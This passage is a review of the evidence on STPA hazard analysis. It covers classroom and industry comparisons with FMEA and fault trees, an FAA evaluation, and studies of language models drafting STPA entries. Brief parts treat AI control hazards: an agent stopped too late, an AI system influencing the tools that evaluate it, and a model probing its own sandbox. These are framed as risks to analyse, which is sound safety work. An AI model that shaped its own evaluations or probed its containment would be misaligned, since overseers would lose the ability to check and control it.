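The claim that STPA works could mean that it finds hazards other methods miss, that different teams using it reach similar results, or that organisations using it have fewer incidents. Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, two teams could each find more hazards with STPA than with a fault tree but find different ones, and a team could find a serious flaw that nobody fixes.

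### A classroom experiment

The easiest claim to test is that STPA finds more hazards, because researchers can compare lists of findings without waiting for an accident. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who ran the experiment, knew of no earlier controlled experiment on the three methods. They randomly assigned 21 students with little experience of safety analysis to three groups of seven.

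Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system. The systems were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. For each method, a group had two hours of training and then up to two hours to produce a common list of safety requirements for the software.

| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
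|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was significantly more effective than either of the other methods, and significantly slower. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The first row of the table is less informative than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of the requirements each system needed, so they divided each group's total by the total from all three methods. The three average shares add up to 100 per cent, so either the groups had almost no requirements in common or the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group reported it. Double counting seems more likely, since three groups studying the same train door would surely find some of the same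 requirements. The score also treats all requirements as equal, so a long list of minor ones would score higher than a short list of vital ones.

For the second row, the researchers sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Even so, STPA's lead over FMEA on this measure was small.

STPA's extra time could also explain part of its lead. If the FMEA groups had continued at the same rate for another 22 minutes, their share would have risen from 33 to about 40 per cent of the original total. But they stopped with time to spare, presumably because they thought they had finished, while the STPA groups worked almost to the limit. STPA may have kept its groups working longer by giving them more useful questions to ask, which is a real advantage.

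The experiment is still the best evidence here that STPA helps beginners find more software requirements, but it produced only nine lists, three for each method. In a stricter version, the researchers would plant known flaws in a design, then count the flaws each group found and the false alarms it raised.

### A closer contest with FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference between the methods. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A colleague with 20 years of industry experience then did an FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. The researchers roughly estimated that both analyses took about the same time.

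STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers' table lists 11 hazards found by both methods, 11 found only by STPA, and eight found only by FMEA. Their diagram instead shows 13 shared hazards and nine found only by STPA. The counts probably differ because two of the STPA entries each matched two FMEA entries, so the number of shared hazards depends on which method's list is used for the count.

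In this case, FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, although STPA's developers claim that their method finds more than older ones do. STPA gave more detailed causes and found two hazards from interactions between components that FMEA had missed. It missed no hazards of this type that FMEA found. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver plays little part in the system.

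Sulaman and colleagues had only one analyst per method, so they could not separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill. The documents they used also included a diagram of the control structure. If the FMEA analyst relied on it, he got some of the benefit of STPA without using the method.

The results support using both methods, since either one alone would have missed at least eight hazards. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) describes aviation guidance, AIR6913, that likewise presents STPA as a supplement to the usual safety assessment of civil aircraft. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for VTT, Finland's technical research centre, recommends adding STPA to HAZOP and other established methods. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the car study included HAZOP, so they cannot show how much STPA would add to it.

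Several earlier comparisons favoured STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA found all the causes in the existing fault trees and some new ones. Another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people making such comparisons had invented STPA or helped develop it. The analysts were also re-examining systems that others had already studied, which may reveal something new whatever the method.

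### Aviation regulators try the method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA on aircraft systems that were already certified. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that about 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the United Nations' aviation agency took part. They took a short course and analysed the systems before seeing records, collected by another team, of what had gone wrong with those systems in service.

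One system was designed to shut down an engine that is stuck at high thrust when a pilot abandons a take-off. Shutting down the engine keeps the aircraft on the runway, but it could be catastrophic in flight. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists three design flaws that could make the software shut down both engines. One of them could do so without any failure if the pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

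The records showed that the system had shut down both engines on an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018. In 2018, the aircraft landed safely, but the crew could not restart the engines and mechanics found no broken part. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

This is better evidence than a long list of possible hazards, because the flaws were real and the original certification had missed them. But two matches don't show how often STPA would miss such a flaw. To find out, the FAA would need to repeat the exercise on many systems and count the events the analysts had not anticipated. It should also have other experts spend the same amount of time re-examining those systems with the standard methods. Ideally, nobody who chose the systems or coached the analysts would know about the events.

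At the end, the participants answered a survey. The percentages are consistent with 16 respondents. All of them said STPA can identify relevant scenarios that regulators overlook today. Asked whether STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 Max accidents more reliably than current practice, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent gave no answer. Some participants had missed part of the discussion of those accidents.

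The survey recorded opinions, not how well the method performed. The two people reporting it also had an interest in the outcome, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. They acknowledge that the participants did not apply STPA to a full certification project and that the participants' agencies took no official position on it.

Thomas and Van Houdt also say that an STPA team usually needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience, and that success is limited without one. This may be true, but it makes failures hard to interpret, because supporters can always blame the facilitator. The Stuttgart students did fairly well after two hours of training, so at least some of the benefit may not require an expert.

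### Do these results carry over to AI?

All of these comparisons involved physical systems (train doors, cars and aircraft). The analysts were examining software controllers, so the results probably apply best to ordinary software with explicit commands and written requirements, such as Google's road-closure program. They are much weaker evidence that STPA works on trained models, because the Stuttgart students received documents explaining how each system worked, while an analyst studying a neural network has no such explanation of how it reaches its decisions.

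Experiments on brakes cannot show whether STPA's advantage would be larger or smaller for an AI company than for a car. It could be larger because many of the company's hazards may come from slow approvals or missing feedback, which an analyst could easily overlook when listing parts and their failures. But analysts may not know all the actions an AI agent can take or be able to define a wrong output, which could make the advantage smaller.

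Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP for their analysis of a coding agent based on how the methods work, without trying them on the same case. Their reasons are plausible, but the car study suggests that such reasons are not enough on their own. FMEA looks poorly suited to software in theory, yet an experienced analyst in that study used it to find many software hazards.

A useful trial would give several teams the same description of a coding agent and the same number of hours. Some would use STPA and others would hold an ordinary discussion of threats. The organisers could plant gaps in the description, such as a pause command that nobody has the authority to give, and see which teams noticed them.

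### Would another team find the same hazards?

Diemert and Weber define "repeatability" as whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. They suggest having several analysts work independently and comparing their unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, but they leave such a study to others. The Stuttgart experiment cannot measure repeatability because only one group used STPA on each system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested language models instead of people and found that the thoroughness of standard STPA varied more than threefold between models from five vendors.

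Human teams probably differ too. Diemert and Weber point out that the control structure depends on the analyst's perspective and strongly affects the rest of the analysis. Berger finds the handbook rather vague on how to identify loss scenarios. Diemert and Weber think fixed modelling steps and a minimum set of causes to consider would make results more consistent, though they base this on their own experience using the method.

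Agreement is simple to calculate once someone has matched the two teams' lists. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Together they have found 25 different scenarios and agree on 40 per cent of them. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. If they worked independently and every scenario were equally easy to find, the total would be about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so both teams would have missed five. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious scenarios first.

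Matching the lists also takes judgement. In the car study, one researcher matched the hazards, and a colleague who checked the work found a shared hazard the first had missed.

#### Is STPA too subjective?

Sulaman and colleagues consider it highly likely that two risk analysts starting from the same information will get different results, whether they use STPA or another method. This disagreement can be hard to see in an FMEA's numerical scores. In their version, the analyst rates severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three ratings. An attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, far below the highest score of 80. If another analyst had rated the probability as 4, the score would have been 60.

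Carlucci and colleagues defend their analysis by pointing out that STPA lets others audit an analyst's judgements, but an audit can settle only some disagreements.

Suppose two teams analyse the same coding agent, and only the first reports that the security staff might stop it too late. An auditor checking the second team's record might find the stop command in the diagram but no entry for giving it too late, an omission the team can correct. Or the second team may have considered the delay but assumed that approval takes one minute, while the first assumed 15. The auditor can then ask the company to run a drill and time the approval.

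Other disagreements are about what the analysis is for. The first team may have counted harm to outside companies as a loss, while the second counted only harm to the developer. The auditor can see this difference in the records but can't determine from them which choice is right, so the stakeholders have to decide.

The reply from Carlucci and colleagues is a good answer to the complaint that STPA hides its judgements, but not to the complaint that the findings depend on whom the company hires. A company that commissions one analysis gets one team's view, however well the team documents it. An inexpensive safeguard would be to have two people draw the control structure separately and compare their diagrams before the team goes further, since most of the later work depends on the diagram.

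### How much staff time does it take?

In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and 32 per cent longer than a fault tree. That is about 13.5 hours of staff time for a group of seven, compared with 11 for FMEA and 10 for the fault tree. The analysts in the car study noticed no major difference. Neither result supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is much cheaper than traditional methods.

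Both studies used small systems, though, and the comparison might change for a large one. FMEA requires an analyst to consider the possible failures of every part, while STPA lets them ignore failures that lead to no hazard. STPA could therefore save a lot of time on a system with thousands of parts.

Other figures for staff time are harder to compare. The 10 to 12 hours that Rismani and colleagues reported for each storyboard boundary leave out the interviews and workshop. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020), a master's thesis, applied STPA to parts of the aircraft. The thesis took seven months, but that includes a comparison with the aviation industry's standard approach, so it is not the time STPA alone took.

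Berger warns that even a narrow system can lead to a long analysis and advises beginners to start with a simple case. She also found that writing so much text can slow a group down, so she suggests that the STPA specialist write while the others contribute ideas and check the results. A budget should also allow for work after the analysis, because each accepted finding needs a solution and someone to test it.

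### Does STPA prevent incidents?

To show that STPA reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations or systems that use it with similar ones that do not. Neither the FAA evaluation nor Google's estimate of the outages STPA could have prevented makes this comparison. Both show that STPA can identify the causes of past events, but not that incidents fell after people started using it.

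A large software company could run a fair test because it has many services and frequent outages. Suppose it chose 20 services at random for STPA and gave 20 similar ones equal hours of ordinary design review. If each service normally had one serious outage a year and STPA prevented a quarter of them, the company would expect 15 outages a year in the STPA group and 20 in the other. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 100 services in each group, the expected counts would be 75 and 100, a gap about twice as large as chance would typically produce.

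This approach doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system. An AI company could study smaller incidents instead. It could record its STPA findings before it starts using an agent, then check how many later incidents the analysis had described. If the analysis had described nine of the 12 incidents in a year, that would be good evidence of foresight, especially if the list of scenarios were short. But it would also mean that the company had failed to prevent nine problems it knew about.

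If the company had fixed those nine problems in time, only the three unforeseen incidents would have occurred. STPA would then appear to have predicted nothing, even though it had prevented most of the harm. The company would therefore still need a comparison group, such as agents given a different kind of safety review.

The experts in the FAA project also said that without clear rules on new methods, companies have little incentive to tell regulators about flaws that only a new method reveals, because doing so could delay certification. An AI company racing its competitors may have the same reason to keep its results private.

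## How much of the analysis can language models do?

Steps 3 and 4 of STPA produce a lot of text. A small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions (four types for each control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four classes for each unsafe control action). Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, use this calculation to argue that engineers need help from large language models.

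Researchers have tried language models on every step of STPA. The models have drafted losses and hazards, drawn control structures, listed unsafe control actions, written and grouped loss scenarios, and checked the links in analyses people had finished. They can produce a usable draft quickly, but very few experiments have measured what the drafts leave out.

### An early test with ChatGPT

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on two systems for which human experts had already published an STPA. One was a car's automatic emergency brake, and the other was software that adjusts customers' electricity use when the grid is under strain.

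The study compared three ways of using ChatGPT for the analysis. In the first, the researchers asked for the whole analysis in one request. In the second, they went through the method step by step without questioning ChatGPT's answers. In the third, experts checked each answer and added their own knowledge before asking the next question. With a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that were not in the experts' published analyses, but it also missed some that were. Both step-by-step versions found everything the published analyses listed and more, and the version with expert checks found the most.

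This does not show that ChatGPT beat the experts. Experts did part of the work in the third version, and no team spent the same extra time without ChatGPT. The published lists were also easy to beat. One entry for the emergency brake states only that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard. It gives no context and would not pass the handbook's test for a well-formed entry.

Qi and colleagues also tested the wording of the prompts. They asked ChatGPT about each of 38 control actions in the electricity system in three ways, which gave 114 sets of answers. A prompt that named the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than a general prompt that gave ChatGPT a role and instructions on output. A team that chose a prompt only by its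 share of correct answers would have found fewer real problems.

### A workflow with two human checks

Raeisdanaei and colleagues left Steps 1 and 2 to people and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, for the rest:

1. Engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure.
2. A program sends the model an image of the diagram, the losses, the hazards and a few example entries. The prompt explains the four types and five parts of an unsafe control action and asks for a set number of them, one per line.
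3. An engineer deletes the wrong entries and adds any others she can think of.
4. The program sends a second prompt, which includes the unsafe control actions and asks for a set number of loss scenarios.
5. The engineer reviews the scenarios in the same way, and the program stores everything as linked records that developers can connect to their code.

The researchers tested this on the aircraft wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, asking for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful, and one correct but useless. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, two earlier evaluations by other teams found no more than about half of a model's output correct.

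The result for scenarios is overstated. The prompt included hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards like these, and the raters accepted all 22. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Without these 22, the number of useful scenarios falls from 49 to 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent. The researchers correctly reply that a scenario can lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action, but the hazard must still belong to the system under analysis.

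Several of the published scenarios also give a single cause instead of an account of how the loss happens, which is the mistake Leveson and Thomas warn about most. One is "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity." The prompt's request for one line per scenario probably encouraged this.

GPT-4o did better as a reviewer. The researchers gave it 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five examples in the handbook and asked which pairs belonged together. It found every link in the handbook and proposed some others. Half of the links it proposed for the radiation therapy example were not in the handbook, but the handbook should have included at least one of them, between the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". This is a good task for a model because an engineer can judge each suggestion in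 seconds and a bad one doesn't harm the original analysis.

### Letting ordinary code decide what to check

A prompt that asks for 50 unsafe control actions leaves the choice of commands to the model. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* instead has the model draft the losses, hazards and control structure, and then a conventional program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. For the two commands in Google's road-closure program, the tool would create eight entries, including one for a late "delete road closure" that the model could not skip.

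The program then checks the finished text for vague words such as "adequate" and for cited standards that are not on a reference list. If it finds errors, it will not produce a PDF or email the report until someone corrects them or an engineer records a reason for going ahead. The model also receives 21 written rules, such as not to invent sources. The researchers tested these rules with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, scoring each response from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without the rules and 1.85 with them.

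However, each blank holds only one unsafe control action, even when a command can be wrong in several ways of the same type. The blanks also depend on the model's diagram, so the program creates none for a controller the model left out.

Differences in the diagrams the models drew may explain much of the difference in their results. The researchers ran the tool with models from five vendors on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Because the tool allows at most four per control action, Claude's diagrams must have averaged at least 46 control actions, while GPT-4o's could have averaged as few as 11 or 12. Both models may have drawn more, since they could mark entries as not applicable. Nobody compared the lists with a human analysis, so the longer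 ones may be more complete or may only divide the same commands more finely.

| Test | Model | Reference answer | Useful or wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, emergency brake and electricity system | ChatGPT | Published expert analyses | Share correct depended on the prompt | Some expert entries with one request, none when prompted step by step |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, wheel brakes | GPT-4o | None, people rated each item | Unsafe control actions: 78% useful, 10% wrong. Scenarios: 98% useful, none wrong | Not measured |
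| *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, brake, pump and drone | Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | None | Not rated | Not measured |

Newer models would probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes. But only the first of these tests had a reference list that could be used to count omissions, and that list was incomplete.

### Generating scenarios and then grouping them

Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary AI company and used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. A separate model instance then sorted the scenarios into the 35 general types. The researchers also used a model to help read the governance documents and check their findings against the sources, and they reviewed that output by hand. They warn that help from a model can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage, so they call their results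 candidates rather than a complete list.

A model that drafts scenarios is likely to favour causes that are common in its training text, such as slow approvals. A model that groups the scenarios can then hide an unusual cause under a general label. For example, it might file a scenario in which the only person allowed to stop the agent is on a long flight under "procedural delay". A separate instance does not depend on the first one's reasoning, but two copies of the same model probably miss the same things. Keeping the original scenarios beside the groups lets a person look for details that the grouping removed.

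An AI company has a further reason to be careful. One of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards (H-7) is that an AI system influences the tools people use to evaluate it. A company that asks its own model to write the hazard analysis of that model's safeguards would create this hazard. Such a request is plausible, because the researchers' imaginary company, which they based partly on public documents, already asks its model to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

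### Is a structured method easier to delegate?

Mylius thinks STPA suits language models better than an open-ended discussion of risks does. STPA divides the work into small, defined tasks and records how each result follows from an earlier one, so a person can check it. Companies could then analyse more systems with less time from scarce experts. He acknowledges that other systematic methods have the same advantage.

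Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, are more cautious. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they surveyed 14 works on using language models to write or challenge the arguments in safety cases. Eight of the works described a test of how well the models did this. Some tests were quizzes on notation, with answers available in online manuals. Others asked a model to reproduce parts of small academic examples that were published before its training ended, so the model may have been repeating what it had already seen. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the models' abilities would extend to a full safety argument.

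Graydon and Lehman were writing about safety cases, but some of their criticism also applies to the STPA experiments. Raeisdanaei and colleagues admit that GPT-4o may have seen the STPA handbook during training. Mylius acknowledges that Graydon and Lehman call such uses of language models experimental, but he expects reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, to become much more reliable soon.

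Graydon and Lehman's other objection concerns the people who use the models, so better models would not settle it. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and researchers do not know how well people do it. The hard part of a safety analysis is the thinking, and engineers may do less of it when a tool saves them the typing. For the system with 20 control actions, an engineer who spends three minutes reviewing each of the 400 entries needs 20 hours. If she has only half a day, she can give each entry about 30 seconds, which is enough to notice bad grammar but often too little to work out whether a command is dangerous.

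A model's draft can also influence the engineer's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem in code review, where a reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently. An engineer could reduce the effect by listing unsafe control actions for the most important commands herself before she reads the model's list. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common patterns of argument and objection, which might help people just as much if the models mostly reproduce those patterns.

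Mylius's argument is convincing for the parts of STPA that consist of working through combinations. Checking one entry against a diagram is also easier for a reviewer than checking a long essay on risk. But the structure mainly helps the reviewer judge the entries that are listed, and finding missing ones still requires knowledge of the system.

### Why a long list is not evidence of coverage

The length of a model's list may depend only on a setting. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' program asks for 50 unsafe control actions whether the system has 30 or 300. If a system had 100 and the model listed 50, of which 45 were correct, raters would find the list 90 per cent accurate even though it missed 55 of the 100.

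A table with no blanks can mislead too. In the five-vendor test, one model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". The log shows the answers were incomplete, but someone reading only the finished table might think the model had considered eight possibilities and ruled them out.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also tries to measure coverage automatically, by searching an analysis for words connected with certain safety principles. The paper's tool analysed itself, using two older OpenAI models. With no written rules, the analysis matched six of the eight principles on matters such as keeping logs, but with the full set of rules, which included those eight, it matched only three. The first analysis was longer, with 144 unsafe control actions compared with 96, so it had more chances to contain the right words. An earlier run had suggested that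 more rules improved the score, but the paper reports failing to reproduce this result. The search also made a false match in an analysis of a car's emergency brake, because of a phrase about reporting failures before a release.

Agreement between models is not a much better test. The same tool can compare lists from several models, but its first version reported total disagreement when the models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared the words in each entry, and the match rate for most kinds of entry rose by 43 to 61 percentage points when the researchers compared meanings instead. Even a high match rate might only show that the models were trained on similar texts and missed the same things.

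Qi and colleagues suggest that models are most useful for identifying widely documented risks that a team has forgotten. Identifying risks specific to one system requires people who know it. If nobody tells the model about the midnight installer in the earlier rollback example, it can complete every entry for the engineer on duty and still miss the danger.

A company could estimate how much a model misses by testing it on the company's own unpublished incidents from after the model's training ended. It would give the model the design from before each incident, then count how many of the causes appear in the model's analysis. Whoever prepares the description would have to leave out hints about the causes, such as a box in the diagram that the original designers had omitted.
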